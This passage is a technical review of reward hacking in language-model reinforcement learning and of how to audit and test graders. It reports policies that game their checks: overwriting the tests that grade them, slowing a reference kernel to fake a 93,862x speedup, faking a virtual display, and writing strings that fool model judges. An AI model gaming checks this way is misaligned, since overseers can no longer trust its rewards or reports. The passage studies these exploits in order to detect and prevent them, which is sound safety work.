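The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the audit and the training run compare the same two test suites on the same tasks, and the policy changed little in 400 steps. The audit also needs the better test suite, which a developer could simply train on instead. The audit is more useful for deciding which test suites to repair first, because 18 of the 250 account for about half of the false rewards. However, it can miss weak tests on hard tasks, where only one or two of the 16 programs may pass.

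The last column of the table shows that the added tests are also flawed. When Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs, only about half were truly wrong. The added tests had rejected the rest for other reasons, such as an invalid test input, a different convention or a time limit. The experiment therefore compares a lenient grader with one that is sometimes too strict, and the stricter grader's false negatives may have offset some of its benefit.

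The average could also hide harm on particular problems. On held-out problems where the original tests were weak, the Qwen policies trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse than the others. With DeepSeek-Coder, they did 1.39 points better, so the results don't settle whether such harm occurs.

Runs of 800 steps with the two other models showed no growth in false rewards either. This is fairly strong evidence for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise more often than not. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

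### Scoring the reasons behind a decision

Most graders check only a final result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can also score the reasoning exactly. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The model must explain a decision by naming the features that settled it. With only 124,416 possible cases, a program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The true score, which has a maximum of 1, rewards naming the features that matter and no others.

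The researchers then weakened this grader in seven ways. One version checks only that the explanation states the right decision. The "sufficiency" version checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, and the "recall" version checks whether the explanation names the important ones. Neither penalizes irrelevant features. Other versions misread features at random, confuse related features, leave out one rule, or use a language model to identify the features the explanation names.

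Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each grader's selection error. This is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with each grader, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two random seeds:

| Grader | Selection error | True score after training |
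|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Language model as reader | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

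Graders that nearly always ranked explanations correctly did little harm, even when their scores were wrong. With the sufficiency grader, the policy learned to name almost every feature. One explanation listed eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. The grader's score rose to 0.94 on new cases while the true score fell.

The decision-only grader ranks explanations no better than a coin toss, but it did less damage than the sufficiency grader. Nearly every rollout stated the right decision and passed, so 137 of the 150 steps had no effect on the policy. Arunkumar and colleagues combine both factors in a formula:

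damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The constant β was 1.81 for graders that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. Each unit of selection error therefore did more than twice as much damage when graders scored too high.

In ten further runs with different software, settings and models, the sufficiency grader always lowered the true score, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of 0.218. Several planned tests did not explain the difference. The constants also fell to 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula can rank graders but can't predict how much a given one will lower the true score.

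Randomly misreading 15% of features left the policy worse than before training, which doesn't fit the theory that random errors only slow learning. Misreading at that rate affects about 80% of explanations. The theory covers random flips of a pass-or-fail verdict, but random changes to a list of features that feeds into a more complicated score don't simply shrink the signal.

The language model's good result is weak evidence for model judges. The model only had to pick out the named features, and the result comes from a single run of 150 steps. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies took up to about 170 steps to settle on the empty outputs that their judge accepted.

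### Training with better tests

Two studies of contest programming found that better tests produce better policies. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, and used reference solutions to compute the expected outputs. The new tests caught up to 95% of a set of faulty solutions, compared with 89% for the original tests. Training with each suite gave these average scores on three benchmarks:

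| Model | Before training | Original tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

The paper prints 56.7 for the first model with the new tests, but the model's individual scores average 53.9. Better tests raised scores by 0.8 to 1.8 points. With one score per setting, any single difference could be due to chance, but all four were increases.

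Much weaker tests had a clearer effect. When Ye and colleagues trained the last model on 10,000 synthetic problems with few tests, rewards quickly approached 1 and the policy learned almost nothing. Its average score fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised it to 57.7, and adding new tests to the remaining ones raised it to 58.8.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, explain why random inputs miss many wrong solutions to contest problems. In one example, a program must compute the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A slow program that walks each path separately finishes in time on random trees, because they are shallow, and times out only on special cases such as a tree that is one long chain. Their pipeline prompts a model to imagine flawed solutions and then write inputs that break them. Among programs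 that pass the new tests, the share that is correct is 11 percentage points higher than with earlier tests. The new tests also accept a larger share of correct programs, again by 11 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with the new tests produced better policies, though some of that improvement may come from fewer false negatives.

Removing false negatives also helps in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it raised the trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5. But a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor predictor of the gain. In another study, a far more accurate checker improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

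### Why the outcomes differ

The two programming studies found similar losses. Zhang found a loss of at most 0.75 points from weak tests, and Ye and colleagues found losses of 0.8 to 1.8 points with larger models and harder problems. Both losses are far smaller than the collapse to 0.6% in the arithmetic experiment.

The difference depends on whether the same exploit works across tasks, not on whether the error is random or systematic. The false positives in MBPP are systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time. But a wrong program that passes on one task usually doesn't help on the next, so the policy has no general trick to learn. A planted keyword, by contrast, works on every task. Of the two false positives in the route puzzle, only the direct jump reliably works on other graphs.

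Graders that were not built to fail can also have errors that policies can exploit on every task. Policies exploited two such graders, the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" and the checker that accepted lists of train labels. The MBPP results therefore support tolerating scattered gaps in a test suite, but not a judge error or an extraction bug that affects every task in the same way.

Zhang's runs lasted longer than it took for the shortcut to appear in the train puzzles, and false rewards still didn't increase. But small models may be unable to find exploits that larger ones would.

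The policy's starting behaviour also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first trained six models on a set of examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two began to cheat within 100 steps and their true reward collapsed.

In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, a harmful phrase that appeared in 5.9% of outputs died out. One difference may be that the arithmetic models could already solve about a fifth of the sums, so they earned reward from correct answers much more often than from the phrase. On tasks that the policy almost never solves, even a very rare exploit can be a major source of reward. A developer could therefore compare how often a suspected exploit appears with how often the starting policy succeeds honestly, and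 check the graders of the hardest tasks first.

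## When a test suite for reward code is adequate

After choosing which graders to check first, a developer still has to decide when to stop checking. Software testers use an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding whether a test suite is thorough enough. A test suite for a grader is a set of outputs whose correct verdicts the developer knows.

### Adequacy criteria in software testing

Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, trace the question of when a test suite is adequate to Goodenough and Gerhart, who in 1975 proposed a standard under which a program that passes an adequate suite contains no errors. Others soon showed that no computable criterion can guarantee this, so researchers turned to approximations. Zhu and colleagues observe that, in practice, testing often stops when time or money runs out.

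An adequacy criterion C takes a program p, a specification s and a test set t. C(p, s, t) can be a stopping rule, which is either true or false, or a measurement from 0 to 1, which a threshold turns into a stopping rule. For reward code, p is the grader, s is the task as its author intends it, and t is the set of outputs with known verdicts.

Structural criteria require the tests to exercise parts of the program or specification, such as every statement. Fault-based criteria measure how well the tests detect faults, and the mutation score is the usual example. Error-based criteria require tests for cases that programmers tend to get wrong, such as a hotel priced at exactly 500 yuan.

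In 1986 Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms that any sensible criterion should satisfy. Four of them are simple:

- Every program has an adequate test set.
- For at least one program, an adequate set is smaller than the set of all possible inputs.
- An adequate set stays adequate when someone adds tests to it.
- The empty set is never adequate.

Two programs that behave alike may need different tests, and so may two programs with similar code. If a model rewrites a grader, the old test suite may no longer be adequate, even if every old verdict stays the same. Testing each component adequately also doesn't guarantee that the whole program is adequately tested. For example, rejecting a boxed answer may be correct for the comparison step but wrong for the reward code as a whole.

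Critics pointed out that the axioms can't distinguish between most of the criteria in use, so they give a developer little help in choosing one. But the axioms did expose a confusion that matters for reward code, between whether a test suite is adequate and whether the program passes it. The original definition of mutation adequacy also required the program to pass every test, so adding a test that revealed a bug made an adequate suite inadequate. This violates the third axiom, so Weyuker dropped the requirement. A developer can likewise check first whether the suite is adequate and then whether the grader passes it. The grader is ready for training only if both are true.

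### Why line coverage reveals little about a grader

The most familiar structural measure is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Its main weakness is that tests can execute every line and still miss a bug. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example in which a function returns one of three codes, for a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The calling code handles the fatal error but treats anything else as success, so it mishandles the recoverable error. Tests for the fatal error and for success execute every line without exposing this bug. A test for the recoverable error would expose it but wouldn't increase coverage.

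The original route grader has the same problem. The routes ABD and BD together execute all its lines, and adding ACD and AB exercises both outcomes of every condition. The grader grades all four routes correctly but still wrongly accepts AD, the direct jump. The faulty default cost of 0 is in a line that ABD executes, so a coverage tool reports that line as tested.

A coverage report cannot reveal a missing check, because there is no line of code to list as untested. AppWorld's tests for the shared dinner lacked a check on the number of payment requests, and no coverage report could have shown it. The same is true of the checks missing from the sorting grader that accepted an empty list and the train grader that accepted a list of labels.

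Low code coverage is still a useful warning. If no test reaches the code that parses fractions, the suite can't reveal a fault there. To find checks missing from the grader, a developer can measure coverage of the task's requirements instead. This means listing the requirements and, for each one, including at least one test output that breaks only that requirement. The method depends on the list being complete, so someone other than the grader's author should write it.

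### The six-check audit in VerifierBench

Some pipelines already apply a very small criterion. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every grader R to satisfy

R(initial state) = 0 and R(reference state) = 1

Requiring a grader to accept the reference state and reject an incorrect one catches graders that accept everything or reject everything. But a grader that accepts only the reference state also meets this requirement, even though it would reject any other correct state. *UI-Mate* treats the requirement as a test of internal consistency, then uses a separate stage to stress-test each grader against the instruction and repair it.

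The closest thing to a full standard is Verifier4Verifier, the audit that Yin and colleagues ran before they used any benchmark's grader as a reference. It tests the grader and its labelled cases together:

1. Replay: run the grader on every case and compare each verdict with the label.
2. Repeatability: run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict stays the same.
3. Provenance: link every recorded verdict to the exact case and version of the grader that produced it.
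4. Consistent labels: confirm that no two cases in a task give the grader identical information but carry opposite labels.
5. Trivial graders: confirm that the cases expose graders that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution.
6. Mutation: change one check in the grader and confirm that at least one verdict changes.

Provenance records which version of a grader produced each result, so a developer doesn't credit a new version with an old one's results. The fourth check finds cases where the grader receives the same evidence for a right output and a wrong one. Editing the grader's code can't fix this, because the grader needs more evidence, such as the state of the database.

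For the last check, Yin and colleagues made 1,410 mutants, between two and 11 per task. Some mutants lack a required check, others accept unconditionally, and others handle test results differently. A crash doesn't count as detection. When a second check hid the change by also rejecting the wrong output, they disabled that check in both the original and the mutant and compared them again. They did this for 87 mutants and regard the results as weaker, conditional evidence.

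The audit excluded 45 of 267 tasks:

| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The harness counted skipped tests and expected failures as passes | 35 |
| The answer key contradicted the rules on default arguments | 5 |
| The harness misread test output and gave full credit to a report with no tests | 3 |
| A browser that failed to start counted as a page with no alert | 1 |
| Repeated runs of the same case gave opposite verdicts | 1 |

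About one task in six failed. A single parser accounts for 35 of the exclusions, which is a good reason to test shared code first. It also makes the failure rate a poor estimate of how often independent graders are wrong. Three of the five defects rewarded missing evidence, because a skipped test, an empty report and a browser that never opened all counted in the policy's favour.

All 222 remaining tasks passed all six checks. Yin and colleagues caution that a grader and its labels can agree and both be wrong, so they settled each disagreement by going back to the task's requirements. The mutation check covers only conditions the grader already tests. The suites contain 798 attacks and 501 cases with an added failure or side effect, but none of the six checks requires a suite to include either.

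### A candidate criterion

The criterion below extends the six-check audit to cover valid variants, side effects and attacks. It is based on a synthesis of the evidence on grader failures and is not an established standard. Nobody has tested whether graders that meet it train better policies. It applies only to graders whose verdicts are already repeatable.

| Condition | Failure it rules out | Main cost |
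|---|---|---|
| The suite exposes the three trivial graders | A suite too weak to tell a useless grader from a sound one | One right output, one wrong output and one valid variant |
| The grader accepts valid variants | Invented rules, such as the ban on editing `__init__.py` | Finding solutions that differ in the ways the task allows |
| Deleting any one check changes a verdict | A later edit that removes a check without anyone noticing | One run of the suite for each check |
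| The grader rejects detectable planted faults in every class | A blind spot that an average conceals | Rules for planting faults, and proof that each result is wrong |
| The grader rejects correct work with an unrequested change added | Side effects, such as a second payment request | A record of the state before and after |
| The grader withstands a stated budget of attacks | Missing checks that nobody thought to plant | Model calls, and a review of each success |

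The first and third conditions concern only the suite, while the others also depend on the grader's verdicts. Separating these two kinds of condition is consistent with Weyuker's third axiom. When an attack succeeds, the grader fails, and the attack becomes a new test in the suite.

The repaired route grader shows how small an adequate suite can be. Testing ABD catches a grader that rejects everything, and testing ACD catches one that accepts everything. ABD is the only cheapest route on this graph, so the developer needs a second graph to catch a grader that accepts only ABD. If C to D costs 1 instead of 2, ACD also costs 5, and that grader wrongly rejects it. Adding AD, BD and AB brings the suite to six cases and ensures that deleting any of the grader's four checks changes a verdict. There is no state to damage, and only 64 routes visit no node twice, so the developer can test all of them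 instead of relying on an attacker, though few real tasks are small enough for this.

The word "detectable" in the fourth condition keeps the criterion achievable, since no test can kill an equivalent mutant. But a developer shouldn't assume that a surviving mutant is equivalent. In Du and colleagues' study of GPU kernels, later inputs killed 431 mutants that had survived every input available at the first screening. Developers should keep unexplained survivors on a list of open questions.

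Each class of fault and each task also needs its own score. The overall score of the official KernelBench check hid both its weakness on precision faults and the large differences between problems. The check missed less than 10% of the faults for half of the problems, but 40% to 73% for the worst group, which was mostly transposed convolutions and reductions.

An attack budget means little unless it specifies the attacker, the number of attempts and what the attacker can see. Zhong and colleagues describe a KernelBench task, three-dimensional average pooling, whose grader computes speedup by dividing the reference kernel's running time by the submission's. An attacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference instead of speeding up its own kernel, and the grader reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers found this exploit twice with access to the code and never in 49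 attempts without it.

The developer should start with the trivial graders and deleted checks, which take only a few program runs and need no model. Valid variants should come before attacks, because a grader that rejects everything also blocks every attack. Planted faults and unrequested changes come next, since an attacker isn't needed to find what a fixed rule can produce. After each repair, the developer should rerun all the earlier tests. The KernelBench fixer blocked legitimate kernels along with exploits, and only tests with valid variants would have revealed this error.

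These tests need not take many resources. Du and colleagues cut the time to compile a mutant from about 200 seconds to 84 milliseconds, which made ten thousand mutants practical. Zeng and colleagues' attack loop also needed few resources, and Gupta and Joshi put the total cost of Rajan's repair loop at $3.60. Deciding which variants a task allows takes more effort because it requires human judgement. A pipeline with thousands of graders could automatically check the less demanding conditions for all of them and have people review variants for shared code and a random sample of tasks.

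### What 3,000 clean samples prove

A developer might prefer a simpler rule, such as testing the grader on thousands of wrong outputs and approving it if it rejects them all. The formula that bounds the share of surviving mutants applies here too. If the grader accepts none of n independent wrong outputs, the largest false-positive rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

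For 3,000 samples, the bound is about 0.1%, which could still allow many false positives over a training run. Egashira and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per step, or 25,600 in 100 steps. On a task so hard that nearly every rollout is wrong, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give about 26 false positives in those steps. To bring the expected number below one, the developer would need about 77,000 samples with no false positives, three times as many outputs as the policy produces in 100 steps. An independent source would also have to confirm that each sample is wrong.

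Training makes rewarded outputs more common, including those rewarded by mistake, so the false-positive rate can rise. If it stayed at 0.1%, the 26 false positives over 100 steps would do little harm. But suppose it doubles every ten steps. The first ten steps then contain about three false positives and the last ten about 1,300. The total is about 2,600, and by the end roughly half of the rollouts are exploits. The test before training accurately measured the initial policy's false-positive rate, but training changed the policy.

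Not every rare false positive becomes more common, and some of the rare phrases in the arithmetic experiments disappeared. But when the policy can't yet solve a task, it produces no correct solutions to compete with the exploit.

The bound also assumes independent samples, but a grader's errors tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which grader failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts, though some of that may reflect question difficulty. By the formula for correlated judges, 3,000 outputs in groups of eight would then be equivalent to about 3,000 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or roughly 640, independent outputs, which would raise the bound to nearly 0.5%.

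The problem is worse when every task has its own grader. If the 3,000 samples cover 1,000 tasks, each grader has been tested on only three wrong outputs, and the bound for any one grader is 63%. The 0.1% figure applies only to the average across graders, and a few bad ones can produce most of the false rewards. Even VerifierBench's average of 15 wrong solutions per task could bound a single grader's rate only at 18%, and its cases aren't a random sample of what a policy would submit.

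### Retesting on the policy's own outputs

Since the policy changes, the developer has to repeat the measurement during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* adds that a false-positive rate needs acceptance and coverage figures beside it, since a grader that can't parse anything has a rate of zero.

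Two measurements are enough for a published report but too few to stop a run that is going wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe several cases in which the errors grew or appeared along the way:

- With a weak judge scoring medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.
- In a run that rewarded agreement with the policy's own majority answer, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.
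- Researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after anywhere from 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

A single check at step 60 would have been too early to catch any of those six biases. A period without reward hacking doesn't prove that a run is safe either. When policies could modify the program that graded them, some tried and failed, went back to honest attempts at the task, then succeeded in modifying it later in the run.

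A practical retest is to have a second source judge a random sample of recent rewarded outputs, since only these can be false positives. If 59 sampled outputs are all correct, then with 95% confidence less than 5% of current rewards are undeserved. Much smaller samples can detect a widespread exploit. Once half of the rewarded outputs are exploits, a sample of ten will include at least one 99.9% of the time. Small, frequent samples are therefore better than one large sample for catching an exploit that spreads quickly. Finding false negatives requires a separate sample of rejected outputs.

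The second source must not share the grader's weakness. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard. A person should read some of the sampled outputs, especially when the reward has risen suddenly.

Any exploit the retest finds should go into the permanent suite, but repairing that exploit isn't enough. Researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject strings that had fooled it, which reduced the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had seen. However, a new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The developer therefore has to search again after the repair, starting from the current policy.

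### Planted faults, attacks or training results

Researchers disagree, at least implicitly, about which kind of evidence should decide whether a grader is good enough. One kind is planted faults, which give a repeatable score and show what the tests miss. Du and colleagues found 643 faults that the official KernelBench check and every existing improvement to it missed, and could name the class of each one. Without such a measure, a developer who adds tests can't tell whether they cover anything new. The main weakness is that the score depends on somebody's list of faults, and a policy can produce wrong outputs unlike any on the list.

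Testers can attack reward code without first listing its possible faults. A confirmed success is a real exploit, and an attacker can find a missing check that no planted fault would have revealed. However, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak, and many other exploits may remain after one is found. In a task from Zhong and colleagues, an agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a fake display process, or replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that prints the expected three. Blocking any one of these exploits leaves the other two. Attacks also don't show whether the grader rejects correct work.

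A third view is that only the effect on the trained policy matters. The best support for it is Zhang's experiment, in which a perfect suite would have improved the policy very little. But the experiment used only small models and short runs. Measuring the effect also requires a better grader, and a developer who had one could train with it instead. Some damage may not show in the score. Zhang cites an experiment in which a correct reward reduced cheating to 3% of outputs, but the policy kept the ability to cheat.

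*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a version of the third approach that requires fewer resources. It combines an audit of how well a grader ranks outputs with a short pilot run that measures how often the reward saturates. Together, these predicted which kind of failure full training would produce, but not how large the loss would be.

When the three kinds of evidence conflict, a confirmed attack should outweigh a high mutation score, because the attack proves that the grader accepts wrong work. If a short training run was harmless despite a confirmed attack, the developer can postpone repairing an exploit confined to one task. But an exploit that works on every task should be repaired before training, because a longer run or a more capable policy may find it.
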